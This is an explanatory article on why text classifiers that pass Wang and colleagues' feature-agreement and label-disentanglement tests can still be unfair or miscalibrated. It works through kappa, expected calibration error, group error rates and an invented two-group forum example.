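# Why a text classifier can pass interpretability and agreement tests and still be unfair or miscalibrated

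## How a text classifier reaches a decision and what can be tested

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, or urgent and routine messages from patients. Organisations use classifiers when they receive more text than their staff can read in time. The classifiers' decisions affect the people who wrote the text, so some researchers try to make classifiers interpretable, meaning that a person can see why a text was assigned to its category.

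Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, propose two tests of interpretability. Both apply to a classifier's features, which are the properties of a text that it uses as input. Each feature has a written definition, such as "contains a threat". A feature passes the first test if independent annotators who apply its definition agree well beyond chance. It passes the second if it does more than restate the label the classifier has to predict. The intended settings are complaint triage, credit underwriting and content moderation, where people need to be able to inspect decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that passing the tests "is not itself a guarantee of fairness or calibration". They do not test this warning, since their experiments on ten classification tasks cover accuracy, agreement and overlap with the label,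 but do not compare error rates between groups of people or stated probabilities with outcomes.

### From text to action

Suppose someone posts this comment under a local news article: "The clerk is an idiot and I'll be waiting outside his office tonight." A simple classifier might use three features: whether the comment contains an insult, whether it contains a threat, and whether it names a social group. For this comment, the first two features are 1 and the third is 0.

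The classifier then combines the values into a score. In the simplest design, it starts from a fixed number, adds a weight for every feature that is present, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With a starting number of −2.5, a weight of 1.5 for the insult and 2.6 for the threat, the sum is 1.6, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−1.6) converts into a score of 0.83. During training, an algorithm searches for the weights that best reproduce the labels people gave to earlier comments. Wang and colleagues use decision trees instead of a weighted sum, so that the effect of one feature can depend on another.

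Many classifiers have no named features. For example, an operator can give a large language model the comment and two options, "flag" or "do not flag". The score is the probability the model assigns to "flag", rescaled so that the probabilities of the two options add up to one. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) evaluates general-purpose models as moderators this way.

A score has no effect on the commenter until someone sets a threshold and attaches an action to it. *Toxic Comments*, the Coral Project's documentation for its comment software, gives a default threshold of 0.8. Our commenter, with a score of 0.83, would receive a warning and a chance to rewrite the comment. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears as normal. If not, the software holds it in a queue for a moderator, who sees the score next to the comment and makes the final decision.

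Coral takes its scores from Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered since 2017. The last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API and found that researchers generally chose thresholds separately for each study, often without reporting them.

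Large platforms separate prediction from action more fully. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Attaching a warning label is another common option. Meta ranks posts in the review queue by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules, so a prediction can affect both whether a person looks at a post and how soon.

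Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, online platforms must explain each restriction to the user concerned and file the explanation with the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. One 180-day total on the database's front page was about 3.8 billion filings, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an explanation must include the type of restriction, the grounds for it and the relevant facts and circumstances. Readable features could help supply those grounds, but they would not show the user whether similar posts by or about other people stayed up.

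Meta is moving more of this work to AI. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) promises a switch to "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests, while people keep decisions such as final appeals over disabled accounts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports complaints from Meta employees that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta replied that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because the systems could make fewer mistakes on average and still make more in some languages.

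In triage, the action is placing a patient in a queue. The *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* of language processing for outpatient referrals describes the task as ordering patients by urgency when specialists and clinical resources are limited. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, apply the same idea to a doctor's inbox. Doctors tend to read messages in the order they appear, so the order influences who gets an answer first. Sorting messages into "urgent" and "non-urgent" doesn't set the order within each group, so Gatto and colleagues have a model compare messages two at a time and rank each one by the share of comparisons in which it is judged more urgent. Clinicians get to every message within a few days. A mistake therefore delays the response, and whether the delay matters depends on what is wrong with the patient.

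Other triage systems use a threshold. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested several on 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They set the thresholds on separate messages and fixed them before the test. In one arrangement they studied, a clinician reviews the messages the system flags.

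### Errors and the base rate

A classifier that flags texts can make two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful or urgent texts that it misses. These rates have different denominators, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Hu found that, on the same test items, the language model Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

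The base rate, the share of all texts that really are harmful or urgent, is usually low. Basu and colleagues had physicians review every message, and they found a hazard in 8.2% of them. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) uses a collection of news comments in which about 8% count as toxic. Plain accuracy means little at such rates. *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (Ashktorab, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dataset in which 90% of comments are non-toxic. A classifier that always answers "non-toxic" is 90% accurate on that dataset but detects none of the toxic comments.

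The base rate also affects how likely a flag is to be correct. If half of 1,000 comments are harmful, a classifier with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% flags 400 harmful and 50 harmless comments, so 89% of its flags are correct. If 8% are harmful, the same classifier with the same error rates flags 64 harmful and 92 harmless comments, so only 41% of its flags are correct. This matters for the evidence on interpretable features because Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments on balanced samples of 1,000 texts, and real complaints or comments are seldom balanced.

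### Three meanings of fairness

Tests of group fairness usually compare error rates between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced *equalized odds*, which requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate (one minus the false negative rate). In other words, among texts with the same true label, the chance of a flag must not depend on the group. A classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds.

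A simpler criterion is equal flag rates, also called demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of texts in each group, whatever their true labels. Even a perfectly accurate classifier can fail this test. If a larger share of messages from older patients is urgent, a classifier that flags exactly the urgent messages will flag older patients' messages at a higher rate, and few people would want to correct that. However, equal flag rates are easy to monitor because checking them doesn't require true labels.

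Counterfactual fairness is assessed on individual texts. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, report a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Under their criterion, swapping the group named in a text may change the score by no more than a small tolerance. But some swaps should change the score, because "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, unlike "That's so straight". Someone therefore has to decide which pairs should get equal scores. Garg and colleagues concentrate on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, where they expect fewer such cases.

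Counterfactual fairness and equal error rates do not imply each other. Suppose the comments that mention one group are all about sport and those that mention another are all about religion. A model could classify every existing comment correctly, and so have equal error rates, yet fail as soon as someone swaps the groups. It could also give identical scores to every swapped pair and still be wrong about most of the comments on religion. (Some fairness measures also conflict with one another, and with calibration, as a matter of arithmetic.)

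### Calibration

A score of 0.83 can usefully be read as a probability only if about 83% of the comments with that score are toxic. This match between predicted probability and observed frequency is called calibration. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes methods that require it within specific subgroups as well as over the whole population.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts texts into bins by score and computes

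ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p_b − y_b|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of texts in bin b, N is the total number, p_b is the mean score in the bin and y_b is the share of its texts that are really positive. This is the version in *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical prediction tasks, which uses ten bins of equal width.

A two-bin example shows how ECE works. Of 100 comments, 80 fall in the lower bin with a mean score of 0.15, and 8 of them (10%) are toxic. The other 20 fall in the upper bin with a mean score of 0.85, and 11 of them (55%) are toxic. The gaps between mean score and toxic rate are 0.05 and 0.30, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. A moderator who removes comments from the upper bin is relying on scores that are too high by an average of 0.30, three times the ECE.

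The weighting by size can hide a small group in the same way. Surana measured an ECE of 0.013 over a whole test set of 20,000 comments and 0.144 on the 83 comments assigned to the group "Jewish". The second figure may be too high, because small samples tend to inflate ECE.

The version of ECE a study uses also matters. Hu compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right, so a toxicity score of 0.1 counts as 90% confidence in "do not flag". Suppose half the comments score 0.1 and none of them are toxic, while the other half score 0.9 and 80% of them are toxic. The formula above gives an error of 0.10. In Hu's version, every answer has 90% confidence, so all the comments fall in one bin. The answers in that bin are right 90% of the time, so the error is zero.

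Researchers also have to choose what counts as the observed frequency, since toxicity exists only in people's judgements. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compares a language model's scores with the share of human raters who called a comment toxic. Where the model gave 0.97, the average share was 0.49. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's scores do not match prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. The Coral Project nevertheless presents its threshold as "0.8 or 80%" and shows moderators a "Toxic Probability Score".

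### What each test examines

| Test | Object | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | A feature's definition | Answers of independent annotators on the same texts |
| Label disentanglement | A feature's values | Feature values and target labels |
| Calibration | The score | Mean score and observed frequency in each bin |
| Counterfactual fairness | The score | A text and its copy naming another group |
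| Equal error rates | The decision, by group | False positive and false negative rates |
| Equal flag rates | The decision, by group | Share of texts flagged |

The two interpretability tests don't involve the weights or the threshold. In the example above, an operator could double the weight on threats or lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 without changing any feature's test results. Either change could alter who gets flagged, and doubling the weight could also alter calibration.

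### Who belongs to a subgroup

Any comparison by group depends on how the researcher assigns texts to groups, and studies do this quite differently. Much of the work on toxicity groups texts by the people they mention. Ashktorab and colleagues filter comments for words such as "lesbian", "deaf" or "african american", which is easy but misses comments that refer to a group without using a listed word. Surana assigns each comment to the first identity it mentions, so a comment about black women counts towards only one of the two groups.

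In triage, it is more natural to ask who wrote the message. Basu and colleagues linked messages to enrolment records with the patient's age, sex, and race or ethnicity. The patient is not always the writer, however, because parents write on behalf of children. Some groups are also very small. Only 62 of the 1,679 patients were recorded as Hispanic, and at the overall hazard rate their messages would contain about six hazards, too few to estimate a false negative rate reliably.

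Language and dialect define a third kind of subgroup. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) compared Perspective's scores for German texts with its scores for English translations of them, and estimated that moderation would affect four times as many tweets and users in German as in English. Both versions mention the same people, so a check based on identity words could miss the problem. Similarly, a good result for comments *about* Muslims would not show how a classifier treats comments *by* Muslims, who often do not mention their religion.

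## How the agreement and label-disentanglement tests work

### Cohen's kappa

The agreement test requires annotators to agree well beyond chance. The usual measure of this is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Suppose annotators A and B read the same 100 comments and mark whether each one contains a threat:

| | B: threat | B: no threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: threat | 40 | 5 | 45 |
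| A: no threat | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 85 comments, but some of that agreement would arise even if neither had read anything. A answers "threat" 45% of the time and B 50%. If both guessed at those rates, they would both answer "threat" on 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5% of the comments and both answer "no threat" on 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5%, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Kappa subtracts the chance agreement and rescales the rest:

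κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of comments on which the annotators gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which guessing alone would have made them match, so κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. A and B disagree on 15% of the comments, which is 30% of the disagreement expected by chance.

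Kappa depends on how common the feature is. Suppose A and B again agree on 85 of 100 comments, but threats are rare: both annotators mark 2 comments, A alone marks 7 and B alone marks 8. Chance agreement is now 83%, and kappa falls to 0.13. The low value is reasonable, since the two annotators rarely mark the same threats. But because kappa varies with how common threats are, equally skilled annotators can get different kappas on different collections of text. Vanbelle and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how often each annotator gave a positive answer, along with more than one measure of agreement.

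Small samples also make kappa estimates imprecise. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Their kappa is 0.69, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 1.00.

Wang and colleagues reject features with a kappa below 0.70, citing a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On that scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement, so 0.70 falls in the middle of a band. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, a child-care study, notes that Landis and Koch themselves called the bands arbitrary. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against such scales because the level of agreement needed depends on its use. They write that 0.70 might be enough for the heart rates of recreational runners, but probably not in medicine.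 By the same reasoning, "contains an insult" in a comment queue and "mentions chest pain" in a doctor's inbox should not need to meet the same threshold.

### Finding features that pass

Wang and colleagues built the agreement test into their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD). They mainly compare LFD with the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), which Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*. TBM is a concept bottleneck model, which means it first predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone.

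TBM uses its classification errors to find new concepts. Suppose two restaurant reviews both praise the food and the atmosphere, but one gives three stars and the other five. A classifier with only those two concepts cannot tell the reviews apart. TBM gives such cases to a language model, which might propose "menu variety" as a new concept. The language model then answers a question about menu variety for every review, and TBM converts the answers to +1, −1 or 0. TBM keeps the concept if it improves the classifier, which is a weighted sum.

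This procedure doesn't check whether a second annotator would give the same answers. Ludan and colleagues tested this afterwards by having crowd workers answer the same questions as the language model, GPT-4. On restaurant reviews, GPT-4 matched the workers on 89% of texts for the median concept. On fake news the figure was 55%, partly because of concepts like "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 had to assess without outside sources. Three of the researchers also rated the concepts from six datasets and judged that 25% largely repeated another concept and 15% gave away the label.

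LFD also starts from contrasts. It groups texts with opposite labels into small, matched batches, such as two angry comments about a town clerk, only one of which is toxic. A proposing model, Grok-4-fast-reasoning, reads each batch and suggests features that might explain the difference. Some features are lexical (about the wording) and others are semantic (about the meaning). Matching helps because, if the toxic comments were about politics and the harmless ones about gardening, the model would be likely to suggest "mentions politics" as a feature.

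Two other models then apply each proposed definition independently. The labelling model, gpt-4o-mini, gives the answers that will later become the classifier's input. The examining model, DeepSeek-chat, comes from a different company than the proposing model because models from one family may have the same blind spots. LFD discards the feature if kappa between the labelling and examining models is below 0.70.

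LFD keeps a surviving feature only if it helps predict the part of the labels that the existing features miss, as measured on texts not used in training. A second feature for insults, for example, would add little to the first. This rule leads to long lists of narrow features, with a median of 21.5 per task against 6 for TBM. It also makes LFD slow and fairly expensive. A dataset of 1,000 texts takes 3 to 10 hours and costs $5 to $15, compared with $1 to $2 for TBM.

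### Checking that a feature does not restate the label

Annotators might agree very well on the feature "the comment is toxic", and it would predict the label toxic almost perfectly. But a moderator who asked why the classifier had flagged a comment would learn nothing from it. The label-disentanglement criterion is meant to exclude such features:

|ρ(f, y)| ≤ τ

Here f is the list of a feature's values, y is the list of target labels, ρ is the correlation between them and τ (tau) is a limit the researcher chooses. Suppose half the comments are toxic, and 60% of the toxic comments contain a threat, compared with 10% of the others. The correlation between "contains a threat" and the label is then 0.52. A feature that matched the label exactly would have a correlation of 1.

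This correlation also changes with the base rate. If only 8% of comments are toxic and everything else stays the same, it drops from 0.52 to 0.39. A limit chosen on balanced samples like those of Wang and colleagues is therefore more lenient when applied to an ordinary stream of comments.

Wang and colleagues set τ to 1 in their experiments, which switched the criterion off because no correlation can exceed 1. They wanted to know whether the matched batches and the rule about added predictive gain would be enough to keep restatements out. The experiments therefore do not show how the filter itself behaves, such as how much accuracy would fall on a task where it rejected many features.

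### How kappa limits annotation errors

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for requiring a high kappa. Suppose every text either has the feature or lacks it. Two annotators each get a text wrong with probability η (eta), whichever way the right answer goes and whatever the other annotator does. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p_o = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η)

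Let q be the share of texts on which an annotator answers yes. It is the same for both, because they have the same error rate, so the agreement expected by chance is

p_e = q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q)

Putting both expressions into the formula for kappa gives

κ = 1 − η(1 − η) / [q(1 − q)]

The product q(1 − q) is largest when half the answers are yes, and it then equals 1/4. Kappa therefore cannot exceed

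1 − 4η(1 − η) = (1 − 2η)²

Annotators who are wrong on 20% of the texts cannot get a kappa above 0.36. To reach a kappa of 0.70, annotators who are right more often than wrong can have an error rate η of at most about 0.08, because 1 − 2η must be at least √0.70, or about 0.84. Wang and colleagues use this limit to bound how much annotation errors can hurt the classifier on new texts. In the ideal case, the errors multiply their bound by about 1.20.

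The derivation relies heavily on the annotators' errors being independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the chance that two models are wrong together as η² + rη(1 − η), where η is the error rate of each model and r is the correlation between their errors. Replacing η² with this expression changes the upper limit on kappa to 1 − 4(1 − r)η(1 − η). A kappa of 0.70 is then compatible with error rates of up to 11% if r is 0.26, up to 18% if r is 0.50, and any error rate if r is 0.70 or more. For example, two models that both classify every sarcastic threat as harmless agree perfectly on those threats, even though both are wrong.

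Errors in the two directions must also be equally likely. Suppose 10% of comments contain a threat, and each annotator independently misses 27% of the threats but never reports one that isn't there. Kappa is then 0.71, so the feature passes. The overall error rate is only 2.7%, well within the limit, even though more than a quarter of the threats are missed. The 8% is an average over all texts, so errors could still be concentrated in comments by or about one group of people.

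The assumption of equal error rates matters because the classifier uses the labelling model's answers, not the examining model's. With different error rates, the upper limit on kappa is (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂). If the examining model made no mistakes, the labelling model could be wrong on 15% of the texts and the feature could still reach a kappa of 0.70.

Finally, the derivation assumes that every text has a right answer. "I'll be waiting outside his office tonight" could be a threat or a reporter's plan. If the definition of a threat doesn't settle such cases, an error rate makes little sense for them, though kappa still measures how much two annotators agree on them.

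### Results on ten tasks

Wang and colleagues ran both methods on ten classification tasks from seven collections of text. Four tasks sort news articles by topic, and the other six involve advertisements, loan applications, consumer complaints, gaslighting on social media, sarcasm and deceptive reviews.

| Measure | LFD | TBM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean balanced accuracy, ten tasks | 0.708 | 0.707 |
| Mean kappa between models | 0.97 | about 0.20 |
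| Mean kappa between people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Mean kappa between people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Largest correlation between a feature and the label | 0.59 | 0.94 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive texts and the accuracy on negative texts, so guessing scores 0.5. The two methods tie on average, and each does better on five tasks. Clear features did not lower accuracy in this comparison. However, each result comes from a single split of the data, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the feature search to see how much the scores would vary.

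LFD scored lower on average than methods without readable features. The best classifier built on embeddings, which represent a text as a long list of numbers, averaged 0.790. On deceptive reviews, it scored 0.870 and LFD only 0.600. Wang and colleagues explain that such tasks depend on context and tone, which a short list of definitions cannot capture. Of the ten tasks, the consumer complaints are the closest to complaint triage. LFD scored 0.565 on them, slightly below a classifier that counts words, and the best embedding classifier scored only 0.630.

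A classifier that uses readable features can still be more accurate than a language model that picks the label directly. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes a search in which a model revises its features based on the classifier's errors. On a task with seven emotions, the resulting classifier was right 41.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% for a language model that chose the emotion directly.

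The kappa of 0.97 between models is weak evidence for LFD, because LFD selects features for agreement between models. The human results are more informative. Wang and colleagues recruited 194 people online and had at least three of them apply each definition to the same 25 texts. They did this for sarcasm, where TBM had been more accurate, and for science and technology news, where LFD had been. On both tasks, people agreed clearly more about LFD's features than about TBM's concepts.

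Still, the average for LFD's features was just under 0.70 on both tasks, even though models had screened them at that threshold. The standard deviations were 0.26 and 0.28, so people must have agreed rather poorly about some of the features. With only 25 texts per feature, the kappa of any single feature is very uncertain.

The labelling model's answers were closer to those of the human majority, with a kappa of 0.99 on sarcasm and 0.84 on science and technology news. For TBM's concepts, the figures were 0.26 and 0.43. Agreement with a majority can be higher than agreement between individuals, because a vote cancels out some individual mistakes. Wang and colleagues conclude that a person who applied TBM's definitions to a disputed decision would often get different values from those the classifier used.

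Part of the gap between the methods may come from their language models. Ludan and colleagues used GPT-4 both to propose concepts and to measure them. In the comparison, TBM used gpt-4o-mini for both steps, while LFD used Grok-4-fast-reasoning to propose its features. Testing both methods with the same proposing model would show how much of the improvement comes from the agreement screen.

### Overlap with the label

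The LFD feature most correlated with a label is "Standard bio template" in the loan task, at 0.59. Wang and colleagues did not switch on the filter, but it would have rejected nothing at the threshold they would have used, τ = 0.60. TBM had at least one concept with a correlation above 0.60 on four of the ten tasks, all of them news topics. TBM beat LFD on five tasks, including three of those four.

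The extreme case is the concept "mention of athlete or sports team" on the task of recognising sports news, which has a correlation of 0.94 with the label. A classifier that uses only this concept has a balanced accuracy of 0.972, compared with 0.980 for the full TBM classifier. Wang and colleagues treat the concept as a near-paraphrase of the label, but mentioning a team is arguably a good reason to file an article under sports. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a concept restates the label or is a legitimate feature that predicts it very well.

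In a separate survey, 38 people rated how independent every feature was of the answer, from 1 (it amounts to the answer) to 5 (it is independent of the answer). LFD's average rating was higher on all ten tasks, with the largest gaps on world news (2.17 points) and sarcasm (1.93 points).

The sarcasm task also shows how a concept that restates the label can pass the correlation limit. Four of TBM's six concepts for the task received the lowest possible rating, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony". None of the six had a correlation above 0.60, so all of them would have passed the filter. "Subtle irony" is close to a synonym for sarcasm, but if a model applies it poorly, its values will not match the label very closely. Catching such restatements therefore requires reading the definitions as well as computing the correlations.

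### When models share errors

LFD uses agreement between models in place of agreement between people. If the models make the same errors, they should agree with each other more than people do. Wang and colleagues tested this on LFD's semantic features for science and technology news. On the five features with enough human ratings, kappa averaged 0.75 between models and 0.39 between people, and the models agreed more than people did on four of the five. When Wang and colleagues allow for shared errors of this size, the inflation factor in their bound rises from 1.20 to between 1.30 and 1.45. They conclude that, for semantic features, kappa between models is an upper limit on the kappa to expect between people.

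But the gap could have other explanations. These five features passed the screen because the models agreed about them, which would raise model agreement above human agreement even without shared errors. TBM's concepts went through no such screen, and on the same task they show almost no gap (0.42 between models and 0.45 between people). The models may also have been more careful than people doing a paid online survey.

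Comparing agreement between models with agreement between models and people helps to separate these explanations. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), two models classified the propositions in a set of arguments and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.751, while two human annotators agreed at 0.450. One of the models, GPT-5.1, agreed with the two people at 0.454 and 0.683, at least as well as they agreed with each other. This suggests that the models were mostly consistent rather than wrong in the same way. In the same study, eight models also judged whether an argument would change someone's mind. There they agreed with one another substantially more than with people, as would happen if they made the same mistakes about how people react.

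*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and that models tend to disagree on texts that also divide attentive human coders. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), however, seven models agreed with each other less than human coders did on all six features. The relation between model agreement and human agreement evidently varies with the task and the models, so anyone who screens features with models needs to have people check at least a sample of those features.

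Researchers can measure shared errors directly when they know the right answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, so adding more models to an agreement test would help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer.

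That last finding supports choosing an examining model from another company, but Gorbett and colleagues found that the benefit is small. They tested 15 models on true and false statements and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one reading method, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With a second method, that share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. The models' individual error rates mattered more than their family. Judging statements is a different task from applying a feature definition, but in both tasks the rate of shared errors depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors.

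Another way to catch shared errors is to test a method on texts with known features. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) generated 200 cover letters with properties chosen in advance, such as years of experience. They could then check whether each feature their method discovered matched the property it was named after. In their method, a language model compares letters two at a time, and a statistical model turns the comparisons into scores. The method then drops features whose scores mostly reflect noise, rather than screening them by kappa. This screen alone would not reveal a language model that consistently misreads a feature, but the comparison with the chosen properties would.

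With these limits, passing the agreement test shows that a definition is reproducible, meaning that another annotator would mostly assign the same values. Passing the label-disentanglement test shows that a feature is not the target label under a new name. Neither test measures error rates by group or calibration, and Wang and colleagues did not measure them separately.

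## A worked classifier that passes both tests and fails on fairness and calibration

Neither interpretability test depends on who wrote the texts or on the score the classifier reports. A small invented example shows how a classifier can therefore pass both tests and still be unfair and miscalibrated.

### One feature and two groups

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments from members of group A and 1,000 from members of group B, and 200 comments in each group are toxic. The forum's classifier has a single feature, "contains a word on list L", where L is a list of swear words. Members of group B often swear among friends, so more of their harmless comments contain a listed word:

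| | A: toxic | A: harmless | B: toxic | B: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word | 160 | 40 | 160 | 240 |
| No listed word | 40 | 760 | 40 | 560 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 200 | 800 |

A program looks for the listed words by exact matching, so anyone who runs it gets the same answers and Cohen's kappa is 1. Each of Wang and colleagues' lexical features also comes with a search pattern, so its kappa is 1 too. Their agreement screen can therefore reject only semantic features.

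Across both groups, 80% of the toxic comments contain a listed word, compared with 17.5% of the harmless ones. The correlation between the feature and the label is 0.55, below the limit of 0.60 that Wang and colleagues would have used. On a balanced sample like theirs, the correlation would be 0.63, and the feature would narrowly fail. But if 150 toxic comments in each group, rather than 160, contained a listed word, the correlation would be 0.58 even on a balanced sample, and the classifier would still flag the same number of harmless comments.

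The classifier's score is the share of toxic comments among all comments with the same feature value. Of the 600 comments with a listed word, 320 are toxic, so their score is 0.53. Of the 1,400 others, 80 are toxic, so their score is 0.06. Over the whole forum, these scores are perfectly calibrated and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. The forum flags every comment that scores above 0.5, which means every comment with a listed word. The results for each group look quite different:

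| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Toxic share of comments scored 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Toxic share of comments scored 0.06 | 5% | 7% |
| ECE within the group | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The classifier flags harmless comments from B six times as often as harmless comments from A. Its main score, 0.53, is too low for A, where it should be 0.80, and too high for B, where it should be 0.40. Comparing the two groups' ECEs would not show that these errors run in opposite directions, because ECE measures only their size.

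*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a larger artificial dataset with the same property. Its points form three clusters, and the scores are too low in one, too high in another and correct in the third. The usual calibration plot, which groups points by score alone, looks nearly perfect because the errors cancel.

Suppose a second forum has the same totals, but the 280 harmless comments with a listed word are split 140 to each group. The false positive rate is then 17.5% in both groups, and a score of 0.53 is correct in both. Kappa, the label correlation and the scores are the same as in the first forum, so the two tests cannot distinguish the fair classifier from the unfair one. Stricter thresholds would not help, because they would accept both classifiers or reject both.

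This example proves that passing the tests does not guarantee equal treatment. Because its numbers are made up, it does not show how often real classifiers have such a gap, which can only be determined by measurements on real texts.

### The same features with a different score

Suppose the forum's software now reports 0.95 instead of 0.53 for comments with a listed word. The feature, its kappa and its label correlation stay the same. The decisions also stay the same, because 0.95 is still above the threshold of 0.5. But the score is now too high by 0.42 on 30% of the comments, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.125. The ECE within A falls slightly, from 0.06 to 0.04, while the ECE within B rises to 0.23. A moderator who reads the scores would think that a flagged comment from B is almost certainly toxic, when the chance is 40%.

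Inflated scores like this can arise unintentionally, for example when developers train a classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. In such a sample, the toxic share of comments with a listed word would be 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.175) = 0.82, so the classifier would give these comments a score of 0.82, although the correct figure on the forum is 0.53. Comments without a listed word would score 0.20 instead of 0.06, and the ECE on the forum would be 0.18. At a threshold of 0.8, the default in the Coral Project's software, this classifier would flag all 600 comments with a listed word, while the calibrated one would flag none.

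The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if only the prevalence changes, meaning that toxic comments contain the same mix of texts as in training and so do harmless ones. The odds of a score s are s / (1 − s). For a classifier trained at 50% prevalence, the correct odds at prevalence p are

s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. At a prevalence of 8%, the correct odds are 4 × 0.08 / 0.92 = 0.35, which is a probability of 0.26. Counting comments gives the same answer. Suppose 16% of toxic comments and 4% of harmless ones score 0.80, which makes that score correct in a balanced sample. Among 10,000 comments of which 800 are toxic, 128 toxic and 368 harmless comments get that score, so the toxic share is 128 / 496 = 0.26.

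The balanced accuracy that Wang and colleagues report would not reveal this distortion, because it depends only on error rates. An operator could correct the scores with the formula, but if toxic comments on the live forum are subtler than those in the training data, the operator needs labelled comments from that forum. The formula also would not make the scores accurate for either group in the invented example, because it would turn 0.82 back into 0.53, which is still too low for A and too high for B.

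### Calibrating each group separately

If the forum knows each commenter's group, it can calibrate the scores separately for A and B, which makes every score correct within its group. Comments with a listed word then score 0.80 in A and 0.40 in B, and the others score 0.05 in A and 0.07 in B.

The error rates are still unequal after calibration. At the threshold of 0.5, the forum no longer flags any comment from B, so it misses all 200 of B's toxic comments while still catching 160 of A's. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 brings back the original false positive rates of 5% and 30%. The two groups have the same error rates only at thresholds where the forum flags everything or nothing. Calibration corrects the scores, but the word list still predicts toxicity less well in B than in A.

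An identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived shows how these quantities depend on one another:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the precision, or the share of flags that are correct. For the original classifier, the identity gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05 in A and 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.80 = 0.30 in B. A and B have the same base rate and FNR, so the whole gap in FPR comes from the difference in precision.

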